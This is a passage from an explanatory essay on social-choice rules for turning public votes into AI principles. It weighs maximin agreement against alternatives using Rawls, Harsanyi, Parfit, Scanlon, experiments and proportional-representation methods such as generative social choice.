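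A simpler limit on the loss in average support applies to any list of statements, and an organiser can calculate it from the votes. Choosing by maximin agreement loses at most the gap between the average and the minimum of the statement with the best average. This is because the maximin winner's minimum is at least as high as that statement's minimum, and its average can't be lower than its own minimum. In the example, the limit is 40 points and the actual loss is 13. If the gap were only five points, the loss could be no more than five.

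The 2011 work also covers parties with different maximum benefits, and for them it defines max-min fairness differently from maximin agreement. It divides what each party gets by the most that party could get, then maximises the lowest of these ratios. In the example, the three groups' highest rates are 95%, 95% and 62%, so the lowest ratio is 0.56 for P, 0.79 for Q and 0.65 for R, and Q is chosen. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* finds that the possible loss grows as the maximums become more unequal, and is greatest when one party could gain a lot and all the others very little.

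Judging each group against its own favourite statement allows for groups that rarely agree with anything, but it makes the result depend on statements that have no chance of winning. If somebody proposed a statement that everyone in group 3 supported and everyone else rejected, group 3's maximum would rise to 100%. The lowest ratios of Q and R would become 0.60 and 0.62, so R would win, although nobody had changed their mind about either. A group could cause this just by submitting a statement written to please its own members. Maximin agreement on the raw rates does not have this weakness.

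### An early comparison with real participants

Bakker and colleagues ran an early test of the three rules at DeepMind in 2022. They asked small groups of people in Britain to write down their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 statements meant to win the group's agreement. A second model predicted how far each member would agree with each draft, and a social welfare function combined the predictions to choose one draft. The participants then rated the chosen statements on a seven-point scale.

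The researchers did not find the pattern they expected, in which statements chosen by the average would have the highest average ratings, those chosen by the minimum would have the highest minimum ratings, and likewise for the product. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, statements chosen by the average had higher minimum ratings than those chosen by the minimum, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

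Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the average already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters, which left little for the other rules to add. The drafts were all attempts at consensus, so there may have been few divisive ones like P, where the rules would choose differently. Prediction error could also explain the odd result. The minimum depends on the single lowest prediction, which may be low by mistake, whereas an average evens out some of the errors.

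The experiment is only indirect evidence about maximin agreement. Its minimum was the rating of one person in a group of four or five, while maximin agreement uses the share of supporters in groups that can number in the hundreds. The statements it compared were also drafts that a model had written for the people who would rate them. On 41% of the questions that had initially divided a group, every member at least mildly agreed with at least one of the main model's drafts, which were chosen by the average. An organiser choosing between P, Q and R might therefore gain more from looking for a better fourth statement than from changing the formula.

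## Moral arguments for and against priority for the least agreeing group

Under maximin agreement, a small gain in support from the group that agrees least can outweigh large losses of support in several other groups. The best-known defence of such a trade is John Rawls's argument that the worst-off have the strongest claim. But Rawls was writing about people who lack rights, opportunities or money, and a group that disagrees with a statement may lack none of these. Defenders of maximin agreement therefore need to show that his argument also applies to disagreement, or give a different one.

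### Rawls's argument

In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), Rawls imagines a meeting, the original position, where people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" so that nobody can tilt the choice in their own favour. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, idea of a good life or attitude to risk. A man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, but behind the veil he has no reason to, because he may turn out to be poor.

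Rawls thought that these people would choose two principles. The first gives everybody the same basic liberties and takes precedence over the second. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, a condition he called the difference principle. He reasoned that people who don't know their place in society would first ask for equal shares and then allow inequalities that left everyone better off. The people who gain least from an inequality therefore have, "so to speak, a veto".

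Rawls compared this to the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty. He illustrated the rule with three decisions, whose results depend on circumstances that the person choosing cannot predict. The figures are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars:

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
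| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Maximin selects the third decision, which guarantees at least $500. Rawls did not recommend the rule for most choices. He thought it reasonable under three conditions:

- The person choosing has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
- They care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options could lead to results they could hardly accept.

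He argued that the original position meets all three to a high degree. The veil hides the probabilities, and the two principles guarantee a minimum that people would not want to gamble with. Other principles might permit serious violations of liberty for a greater total benefit.

A vote on AI principles fits these conditions poorly. The organiser knows roughly how many people in each group agree with each statement. A group in which 62% agree with a statement might care a good deal about finding one that 75% agree with. Few results are intolerable. For example, a person who dislikes the rule that an AI should trust medical journals over pharmaceutical companies can live with it. Intolerable results are more plausible for statements about topics such as surveillance or discrimination.

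Rawls also limited his principles to the basic structure of society, meaning the main political and economic institutions that shape people's lives from birth. He compared people's positions by their primary goods, the things anyone would want whatever their plans: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and a sense of their own worth. He deliberately did not measure how satisfied people were. He suggested that the least advantaged could be, for example, everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, though he admitted that any such line was somewhat arbitrary.

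Rawls refused to treat every interest group as a separate position. Dairy farmers and wheat farmers want different things, but a theory that counted each such group separately would become unmanageable. In his theory, if free trade benefits the least advantaged, an industry that loses its tariffs has to accept it. Under maximin agreement, the same industry could block free trade if the organiser counted it as a group.

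Some uses of AI belong to the basic structure. Courts already use risk-assessment algorithms to help decide on bail and parole, and an AI that most people relied on for information could affect their opportunities too. The case is harder to make for a chatbot's sense of humour. Rawls's argument might therefore apply to a few parts of a value specification, but applying it would require identifying who lacks primary goods, which a vote does not measure.

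### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment before Rawls did and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One job is dull and badly paid. The other is excellent, but it is in Chicago and taking it requires a flight. The worst possible result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin selects the dull job, however safe the plane and however good the other job. By the same reasoning, maximin would rule out ever crossing a street.

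Harsanyi's own version of the veil gives each person an equal chance of becoming any of the n members of society. If u₁, …, uₙ are the members' levels of utility, the person choosing can expect:

(1/n) × (u₁ + … + uₙ)

If a person has an equal chance of being anyone in a society, their expected utility is the society's average utility, so a person who wants the highest expected utility picks the society with the highest average. Suppose two people have a utility of 10 and a third has 1 under one arrangement, while all three have 5 under another. Harsanyi prefers the first arrangement because its average is 7, while maximin selects the second because its worst-off person has 5 rather than 1. Harsanyi thought that people could not avoid probabilities by refusing to use them, because a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst result were almost certain.

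He also argued that maximin seems sensible only where it agrees, or nearly agrees, with expected utility. In Rawls's own table, for example, the third decision has the best minimum, and if the three circumstances are equally likely, it also has the highest average, $633 compared with $433 for each of the others.

Harsanyi also objected to the difference principle on grounds of justice. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. The difference principle favours the cancer patient as the less fortunate, but Harsanyi thought it obvious that the drug should go to the patient it would help more.

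Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle" and did not tell doctors how to treat their patients. Harsanyi called this defence inept. He argued that a government dividing doctors and hospital beds among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice, and he saw no reason why morality should change above a certain number of people. Harsanyi is right that the number of people makes no moral difference, but his example is unfair to Rawls, who had set health care aside by assuming that everyone's physical needs fall within a normal range.

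Rawls gave a better answer in the same article, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974). He distinguished maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and set out to defend the standard without relying on the rule. One of his arguments is that people who make an agreement must be able to keep it. Someone who agreed to a rule that maximizes the average might lose basic liberties for the benefit of others, and could not honestly promise beforehand to live with that. This argument does not assume that people are unusually afraid of risk, but it is strongest for losses they could not accept.

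Moehler (2018) concludes in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals more than about decision theory. Rawls wanted a model of reciprocity between independent people, while Harsanyi wanted an impersonal judgment that adds up everyone's utility. If that is correct, better mathematics will not settle their dispute.

Harsanyi's argument would favor overall support rather than the average of the groups' agreement rates, because a person with an equal chance of being anyone is more likely to end up in a large group. Even overall support would be only a rough guide, because Harsanyi wanted to count how much each person gains or loses, which agreement rates don't measure.

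Rawls also discussed the objection that, under the difference principle, a gain of a billion dollars for the better-off could depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He answered that such cases would not arise in a society with equal liberties, fair opportunity and a competitive economy, because in practice the fortunes of different classes are linked. Agreement rates are not linked in this way, so a statement can gain one point in the lowest group and lose thirty in every other, and maximin would require the organiser to accept the change.

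### Priority without a veto

In the 1990s, the philosopher Derek Parfit separated concern for the badly off from both equality and maximin. On the priority view he described, benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. One way to express this is to add up the square roots of people's levels of well-being. Raising someone from 1 to 4 then counts as much as raising someone else from 100 to 121, because each change adds 1 to the total. Raising the second person to 130 instead would add more, so the worse-off person's stronger claim can be outweighed by a large enough benefit to someone better off.

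Parfit developed the priority view partly in response to the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, a disaster that makes everyone as badly off as the worst-off person improves the world in one respect, even though it helps nobody. Many people find this absurd. The priority view avoids the objection because harming the better-off produces no benefit to weigh.

Maximin also mostly avoids the levelling-down objection, because it never ranks a statement higher when other groups like it less. Plain maximin can ignore a drop in those groups' agreement, though leximin does not. A milder problem remains, since both rules will give up a great deal of agreement elsewhere for a tiny gain in the least agreeing group. Someone persuaded by the priority view would prefer the product of the groups' agreement rates, or another formula that gives low rates extra weight without ignoring the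 high ones.

T. M. Scanlon proposed a different test in an essay for *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams. He held that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. The test compares the burden a rule would place on each person with the burdens the alternatives would place on others. This often favours the person with most to lose. But Scanlon denied that it always favours the worst-off, because the strength of a person's complaint also depends on how bad their situation is and how much an alternative would improve it.

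Suppose people are voting on whether an AI should explain how to reverse an opioid overdose. Some object that this condones drug use. Others might die without the information, so their complaint against a ban is much stronger than the objectors' complaint against allowing the explanation. Scanlon's test compares the strength of these complaints, so it would support allowing it even if 80% of one group voted against it. To apply the test, the organiser would need to know people's reasons, which vote percentages don't show.

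### From the worst-off person to the least agreeing group

The group that agrees least with a principle may not be badly off. Doctors might vote against a rule that AI systems should offer patients a second opinion, because it would undermine their authority or because they expect the advice to be poor. If doctors agreed least, maximin agreement would give a well-paid profession priority over the patients who stood to benefit.

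In the 2023 policy trial, the groups that agreed least with the medical guidelines included women and Black people, who have good grounds for complaint about their health care. Republicans agreed least with the vaccine guidelines, but Rawls would not have counted them as least advantaged on that basis. The maximin rule gives priority to the least agreeing group in both cases.

The maximin rule can miss a group that is badly off. People who have learned to expect little may agree with a modest proposal that better-off people would reject as inadequate. If 85% of poor participants and 60% of rich ones agree that an AI should give basic legal information, the rule gives priority to the rich. People may also oppose a principle because of its effect on animals or future generations, without expecting to be any worse off themselves.

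*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that combined preferences may not reflect people's welfare or the norms they could accept. It proposes asking people directly for judgments about norms, possibly in ways that give priority to the worse-off. An organiser who wanted to use Rawls's or Parfit's argument could follow this advice by estimating how each principle would affect disadvantaged people and treating their votes as one piece of evidence.

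A group is also not a person. Suppose 1,000 people belong to a large group and 100 to a small one, and they vote on two statements:

| Statement | Large group (1,000 people) | Small group (100 people) | People who do not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 80% | 60% | 240 |
| G | 70% | 65% | 335 |

Maximin agreement selects G. Compared with F, G has the agreement of five more people in the small group and 100 fewer in the large group. If all these people have equal stakes, neither Parfit nor Scanlon gives a reason to prefer the five. Scanlon's test does not add up complaints, so the 100 do not automatically take priority either, but it also does not treat a person's complaint as stronger because others in their group share it.

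Applying maximin to individuals instead of groups would not help, since a single dissenter could then block any statement. Giving a group priority therefore needs a separate reason, such as its members' vulnerability or a history of losing every vote. These reasons are often good, but they cannot be derived from the vote itself, and they apply to only some groups.

### The argument from legitimacy

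A more natural defence of maximin agreement does not treat disagreement as a form of hardship. If an AI system is going to inform, advise and sometimes refuse almost everyone, its rules should be acceptable to people of every outlook. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, developed this approach in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the aim should be to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. People would still disagree about which theory was true, and many would see the one built in as someone else's values imposed on them.

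Gabriel considered several ways to choose values for AI. One is to look for values that different traditions already share, with human rights as the main candidate. Others are to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, or to combine their actual views by voting.

The search for shared values draws on Rawls's later work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that in *Political Liberalism* (1993) he treated disagreement over religion and philosophy as effectively permanent in modern societies. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for different reasons. A Muslim, a Catholic and an atheist could agree that an AI should not deceive its users. The believers might appeal to religious commandments and the atheist to people's right to make their own decisions.

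On this view, the lowest agreement rate measures something that matters directly. Even rich doctors' disagreement counts, because they have to live with the rules like everyone else. One group's enthusiasm cannot make the rules acceptable to another. Groups matter too, at least where their members share a religion or a political outlook, because the consensus has to span these differences. There is less reason to give the same status to an age group, such as people aged 35 to 44.

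An "agree" vote is weak evidence of an overlapping consensus. Rawls contrasted such a consensus with a truce, which each side keeps only while it lacks the power to get more. Two groups could agree with the same statement on either basis. And if 62% of a group agrees with a statement, calling it acceptable to the group ignores the other 38%.

Legitimacy also seems to require enough agreement rather than as much as possible. A rise in a group's support from 30% to 70% makes a big difference. It is much less clear that a rise from 70% to 72% makes the rules more legitimate, or that it could justify losing 13 points in two other groups. The argument therefore supports a minimum standard for every group better than it supports maximin.

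Rejecting a statement also has consequences. If every proposal about how an AI should discuss abortion fails, its answers will depend on the developer's own rule or on tendencies learned in training, which nobody voted for. The group that blocked the proposals may like this result even less than the proposals themselves.

Some writers also question whether one set of terms has to suit everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for many AI systems, each following norms that the people it affects have agreed on for its role. A religious school and a sexual health clinic could then use AI systems with different rules. The legitimacy argument is strongest when people cannot choose another system, such as when a government office uses AI to decide on benefits, and when limits apply to every version of a model.

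Gabriel's later work puts more weight on process. He and Geoff Keeling argued in *A matter of principle?* (2025) that AI systems should follow principles that come out of a fair process and can be justified to the people they affect. A majority vote with protected rights could also meet this standard, since people often accept a decision they voted against because they had a fair hearing and might win next time. To be preferable by this standard, maximin agreement would have to be fairer than such a vote, and searching for agreement does not by itself show that it is.

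### When the least agreeing group is hateful

Suppose an algorithm finds three opinion clusters, and the smallest consists mainly of people who think some races inferior:

| Statement | Group 1 (60% of people) | Group 2 (35%) | Group 3 (5%) | Overall | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally whatever their race | 97% | 95% | 10% | 92% | 10% |
| Keep answers short unless asked for detail | 70% | 65% | 66% | 68% | 65% |

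Maximin agreement ranks a statement favoring short answers far above one supporting racial equality. The racists can block the equality statement, but they can't impose their own views, since a statement demanding that the AI insult people of other races would get almost no support in the other two groups and also fail. Blocking is still a serious power, because a document with no rule on equal treatment leaves other people less protected.

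Rawls's theory excludes this case. Behind the veil of ignorance, a racist does not know his own race, so it would be irrational for him to choose racist principles. Rawls denied that such principles were moral conceptions at all and called them "means of suppression". Participants in a real vote know who they are, so maximin agreement includes the veto from Rawls's theory but lacks the veil that kept people from misusing it.

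The obvious remedy is to guarantee certain rights that no group can vote away. Equal treatment would go into the document whatever its score, much as Rawls placed basic liberties ahead of the difference principle. These rights have to be set before the vote, because checking the finished clauses against a list of rights, as Konya and colleagues did in 2023, can catch a clause that violates a right but can't restore a right that a group has already blocked.

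Adding a list of rights that doesn't depend on agreement across groups means giving up the claim that every group supports everything in the document. A longer list also leaves less for the public to decide. Someone other than the public has to write the list. Human rights treaties are a good source, but they leave hard questions open, such as where free expression ends and harassment begins.

Another remedy is to discount unreasonable objections. Rawls and Scanlon both relied on some idea of what is reasonable, and an objection that denies other people equal standing would fail on either account. This is more precise than excluding a whole group, whose members may have good views on other subjects. However, the organiser would have to collect reasons as well as votes, and then judge the reasons. A company doing this could be tempted to find its critics unreasonable. The rule would also lose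 its main practical attraction, which is that anybody can check the result by counting.

A threshold is easier to check. If a statement needed only 50% agreement in every group, groups could no longer hold out for small improvements, but group 3 would still block the statement supporting racial equality. To prevent this, the organiser could require 50% only in groups that together contain 90% of participants. The statement would then pass.

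The same would be true of a statement that an AI should report members of a small religious sect to the police, if 97% of group 1, 95% of group 2 and 10% of the sect agreed with it. The percentages are the same as before, but here the small group's objection should succeed. A formula that uses only agreement rates and group sizes cannot distinguish the two cases, but a floor of rights can, because it would include equal treatment and exclude religious persecution. The floor is therefore the strongest of the three replies, even though it means accepting that some of the most important principles do not depend on the vote.

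### What people choose in experiments

Philosophers' examples appeal to intuitions that other people may not share, and researchers have tested these intuitions in several experiments. The researchers asked participants how to share out benefits rather than how to combine votes, so the results are more relevant to the welfare arguments than to the legitimacy argument.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, studied an AI assistant in a tree-harvesting game where some players had fields full of trees and others had fields with few. Participants chose between a principle that told the assistant to produce the largest total harvest and one that told it to help the worst-off players. Some chose behind a veil, without knowing which field they would get, and others already knew their field. The five studies had 2,508 participants in total,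 according to *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, a Nautilus article by members of the team.

People behind the veil of ignorance were more likely to choose priority for the worst-off. Neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained the difference. They also mentioned fairness more often in their reasons, and were more likely to keep their choice once they knew their own position and had a selfish reason to change it. This is some evidence for Rawls's view that the veil does more than make people cautious.

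It is weaker evidence for maximin. Participants had only two principles to choose from, so a person who wanted a large harvest with a decent minimum could not say so. The researchers told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that results might change with other uses of AI or in other cultures. The study also suggests a different reform from maximin agreement. An organiser could ask people to choose principles without knowing how they would be affected, and then count their votes in the ordinary way. This is feasible for deciding who gets an assistant's help, but not for questions where religion matters, because people can't be made to forget their religion.

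In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared the sum of the groups' benefits with their product. They asked American adults which of three health proposals was the best compromise among three equally large groups. In one example, a proposal saved two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another saved every group $51. The first proposal has the larger sum (203 to 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

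Each version of the task had 102 participants, and some versions included charts. In the cases where the two formulas disagreed, they chose as follows:

| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% |
| Bars whose area represents the sum | 76% | 12% |
| Boxes whose volume represents the product | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |

The remaining answers went to the third proposal. Support for the product was highest with the charts that should have favoured the sum, so the charts probably did not create the preference. The results from the version without charts are less reliable. Even when both formulas favoured the same proposal, only 42% of answers in that version chose it, compared with 33% expected from random guessing.

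These results are stronger evidence that people dislike the sum than that they like the product. Every benefit in this set of scenarios was 1, 51 or 101, so the sum and the product can have different outright winners only if one proposal offers 1, 101 and 101 and another offers 51 to everyone. The equal proposal also has the highest minimum, so someone who cared only about the worst-off group would have given the same answers as someone who favored the product. Moore and colleagues also compared the product with the minimum separately and report a strong preference for the product. If people judge agreement rates as they judge money and waiting times, they would want low rates to count for more than high ones, but they would not want the lowest rate alone to decide.

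From the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer and their colleagues offered a wider choice to groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland. The students discussed four principles for distributing income: the highest possible minimum, the highest average, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between rich and poor. Their payment depended on the principle they agreed on and on an income class they drew at random afterwards, so they were actually choosing behind a veil of ignorance.

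Roughly three quarters of the groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and almost none chose the highest possible minimum. Moore and colleagues list this work among the evidence that people prefer a larger total to a better minimum, but most groups would not accept the highest average without protection for the people at the bottom. The groups had to negotiate how high the guaranteed minimum should be. The organiser of a vote on AI principles could likewise ask participants to set the lowest acceptable agreement rate before anyone sees how the statements have scored.

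## Choosing a whole set of principles

Even if participants set a minimum agreement rate, the organiser would still judge statements one at a time, but a value specification works as a whole. Anthropic's public constitution contains 75 principles, and the 75 statements with the best individual scores may not form the best set.

### Principles that conflict

The public constitution tells the model to choose the answer that is "as helpful to the user as possible" and also the one that is least harmful. Two other principles are harder to reconcile, because one favours the answer most likely to take questions "without filter" and the other rules out advice on how to break the law. If a user asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's shed, the first favours explaining how and the second favours refusing.

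The votes don't show which principle should take priority when two conflict. If 90% of a group agree with each of two principles, at least 80% agree with both. Those people might all rank the first principle higher, or all rank the second higher, and the agreement rates would be the same. *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that the team included each principle independently of the others, "leaving the question of trade-offs up to the model".

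In training, a model compared pairs of answers against a principle, so conflicting principles could lead it to prefer opposite answers. The balance between them depends partly on how often each idea appears in the list. The team merged similar statements to avoid accidentally giving any idea extra weight, but honesty or truthfulness still appears in at least five principles, while accessibility for people with disabilities appears in one.

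An organiser could ask participants about the conflicts directly. Seventy-five principles form 2,775 pairs, but most pairs rarely conflict, so a few dozen questions might cover the important conflicts. Concrete cases would probably work better than abstract rankings, and the study recommends having participants judge how a model should behave in particular cases.

### When two divisive statements beat a compromise

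Suppose that two groups vote on three statements:

| Statement | Group 1 (%) | Group 2 (%) | Lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Maximin agreement selects C. But if the organiser tossed a coin between A and B, each group would have an expected agreement rate of 55%, five points higher than under C.

To find the best lottery, let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities of choosing each statement, and let t be the lower of the two groups' expected rates. The organiser makes t as large as possible, subject to:

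90p_A + 20p_B + 50p_C ≥ t

20p_A + 90p_B + 50p_C ≥ t

p_A + p_B + p_C = 1, with no probability below zero

This is a linear program, because each line only multiplies the unknowns by fixed numbers and adds them up. Standard software solves such programs quickly, even with thousands of statements, but this one is small enough to solve by hand. Adding the first two lines gives 110(p_A + p_B) + 100p_C ≥ 2t. The probabilities sum to 1, so t can be at most 55 − 5p_C. This limit is highest when C has no chance of winning, and both groups reach 55% only if A and B are equally likely. With more groups, some best lottery always uses no more statements than there are groups.

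However, a lottery is an odd way to choose principles. If the organiser draws once, the winning principle applies to everybody, and one group has to live with a principle that only 20% of its members support, even though it had a fair chance in the draw. If the model made a new draw for each conversation, the same question would get different answers on different days, and a user who disliked a refusal could keep asking until a draw produced a different answer. That inconsistency might be tolerable in the style of a joke, but not in responses to requests about weapons.

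A better use of the result is to put A and B in the same document. This works if they concern different subjects, such as religion and firearms. Suppose there is room for two principles. Scoring statements one at a time selects C and then either A or B, which are tied. The average agreement rates for each pair are:

| Pair | Group 1 (%) | Group 2 (%) | Lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55 | 55 | 55 |
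| A and C | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| B and C | 35 | 70 | 35 |

The best pair leaves out the statement with the best individual score.

An average of 55% doesn't show how many people in each group would accept the pair. In group 1, 90% agree with A and 20% with B, so only 10% to 20% agree with both. The rest might accept B for the sake of A, or they might reject the whole document because of B. To find out, the organiser would have to have people vote on rival packages. If A and B contradict each other, including both leaves the model to resolve the conflict.

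### How the rest of a policy changes what helps the worst-off

A principle's effect on the worst-off group can depend on what else is in the document. If the document contains only A, adding B raises the lower group average from 20% to 55%. If it contains only B, adding another statement with the same support as B leaves the lower average at 20%.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) prove a related result about automated decision rules, such as those for allocating kidneys or food aid. In their simplest example, a rule decides which of two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben, gets each of two goods. Both benefit equally from either good, so someone who wants to help the worst-off person wants Ann and Ben to get one each.

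Suppose a researcher asks this person only who should get the first good. The person would say Ann if the rule gives the second good to Ben, and Ben if it gives the second good to Ann. Flanigan and Si assume that people weigh all the possible rules equally, so the two cases cancel out. This person's answers then look the same as those of someone who doesn't care about the worst-off at all, however many such questions the researcher asks.

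The cancellation is exact only in special cases, but with three or more recipients, and under fairly mild conditions, every comparison of this kind depends on the rest of the rule. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people about their priorities directly, then using those priorities to interpret their answers about particular choices.

Their result is about learning one person's views rather than combining the views of many, but votes on separate statements have the same limitation. A participant might accept a principle she dislikes as long as the whole document is fair, but she cannot express this by voting "agree" or "disagree" on each principle.

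### What happens to contested questions

If a question divides the groups, statements on either side of it will usually have low agreement in at least one group, so the finished document may not answer the question. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that two opposing statements in Anthropic's trial failed for lack of consensus between the opinion clusters. One would have had the AI put the "common good over individual preferences or rights", and the other "personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare".

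The public constitution still includes both values, with one principle on encouraging "the common good between humans" and another on respecting "human autonomy", but it doesn't rank them. Many people can support two popular values, but they are more likely to disagree about which matters more. A search for agreement therefore tends to remove statements that would settle conflicts between the remaining principles.

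The model has to respond anyway, and even refusing to take sides is a choice about how to treat the user. If someone asks for help finding a loophole in water restrictions during a drought, helping would put individual liberty ahead of the common good, and discouraging the idea would do the reverse.

The developer's instructions and the habits from training that fill such gaps may not be neutral. In the survey test, both of Anthropic's trained models answered more like liberals than like conservatives. The differences were small but statistically significant. Switching to the public's constitution made no measurable difference to this lean.

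Organisers could list the contested questions and hold a second vote on how the model should handle them. The options could include presenting both sides, asking what the user prefers or following a rule the developer has published. People who disagree about liberty and the common good might well agree on one of these. If they don't, readers can at least see from the list which decisions the developer made alone.

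### Rules that choose sets or protect groups by size

Parliaments and committees also have to represent people as a set, so voting theorists have studied similar problems for decades. Some of their rules choose several options together, and others limit which single option can win. They make very different promises to small groups. The table compares the promises to two groups, each of whose members all want the same thing:

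| Approach | Group with 20% of participants | Group with 1% of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian committee rule | The same priority as any other group the organiser recognises | The same, if the organiser recognises it |
| Balanced justified representation, with five statements | At least one member gets a statement as good as the group's favourite | Nothing |
| Core | At least as much as a 20% chance of its favourite | At least as much as a 1% chance of its favourite |
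| Proportional veto core | A veto over roughly the 20% of options it likes least | A veto over roughly the 1% it likes least |

An egalitarian committee rule selects the set that is best for the worst-off group. It extends maximin agreement from single statements to sets, and it would have selected A and B in the example. Like maximin agreement, it ignores group size and does not guarantee any fixed level of support, only that no other set has a higher minimum.

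The result depends on how the organiser scores a set. Average agreement suits a value specification better than counting only the principle each group likes most, because every principle applies to everyone. Counting only the favourite can make sense when voters elect a committee, where it means counting the member who represents each voter best. By that measure, A and B together score 90% in both groups, but a document would also score well with a group that loved one of its principles and detested the other 74.

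There are more than 10^68 ways to choose 75 statements from 275, so nobody can compare them all. A linear program that can include part of a statement can get close to the best average score. With two groups, it has a solution with at most two partly included statements, and rounding them up or down makes little difference to the score.

### Slates that represent different views

Justified representation protects any sufficiently large group with a shared view, so the organiser doesn't have to define the groups in advance. If n people are choosing k statements, a group needs at least n/k members to deserve a statement.

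*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a stronger version called balanced justified representation. It matches each of the k statements in a slate to an equal share of the n participants. The slate fails the test if there is a group of at least n/k participants who would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, and who all rate their matched statements below that level.

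With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members to be covered by the guarantee, so 19 people with identical views would not be. With 75 statements and the 1,002 participants in Anthropic's trial, 14 people would be enough. Even for groups that are large enough, the guarantee is modest, because only one member needs to have a good match.

Fish and colleagues use a language model to write the statements, so the slate can include ideas that no participant put into words. At each step, the model looks for a statement that n/k of the remaining people would rate highly, scoring each candidate by the lowest rating within that group. The process matches these people to the statement, sets them aside and repeats with the rest. It therefore applies maximin within each bloc, although different blocs can want opposite things.

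In a pilot on abortion policy, the process condensed the opinions of 100 Americans into five statements. The researchers then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements, 20 to each. Of these people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. These figures cover only the statement matched to each person, who might have rejected the other four.

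Limiting the number of statements is crude, because one statement can be much longer than another. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel with the same main title, limits the total number of words instead. If nine out of ten people hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite view, statements of the majority view have to fill 90% of the slate. In a slate of 100 words, a group of 1% controls one word. The team tested the method on drug reviews and a Polis consultation, where it beat four alternatives on satisfaction and proportionality. The team also proved that the guarantee weakens only gradually as the language model makes more mistakes.

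A slate describes disagreement well but works poorly as a set of rules, since a model can't obey five conflicting statements about abortion. The model can report them, though, and on contested questions it could use a slate to decide which positions to present and roughly how much space to give each one.

### The core and Nash welfare

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) described generative social choice as the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation. Two papers from 2026 offer other kinds of guarantees.

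Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use the core, a concept from the theory of cooperation and bargaining. A lottery over statements is in the core if no group could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements as it liked. A group of 20% could give its favourite statement a 20% chance, so a lottery that every member liked less than that 20% chance would not be in the core. This guarantee covers groups of any size, but it is weaker for smaller groups.

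A lottery that maximises Nash welfare, here the product of all participants' expected benefits, is always in the core. Suppose 80 people want only X and 20 want only Y. If the lottery picks X with probability q, the product is q^80 × (1 − q)^20, which is largest when q is 0.8. Maximising the lowest expected benefit would instead give X and Y equal chances, and a majority vote would always select X.

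In a simulation, Blair and Larson used linear programs to look for coalitions that could improve on a lottery. They found none for the Nash lottery. When they instead chose the statement with the largest total benefit, coalitions could gain more as the simulated preferences became more polarised.

The method has to list every possible statement, and the number of statements grows very quickly with their length. Blair and Larson shorten the list by choosing words in chunks, but they prove that in the worst case this can lose nearly all the achievable Nash welfare. The outcome is also still a lottery, so it keeps the drawbacks of using a lottery as a rulebook.

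### The proportional veto core

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) look for a single statement and protect minorities by giving them vetoes. A coalition containing a share s of participants can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains more than a share 1 − s of all alternatives. For example, a coalition of 30% of participants can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the alternatives. The proportional veto core is the set of statements that no coalition can block.

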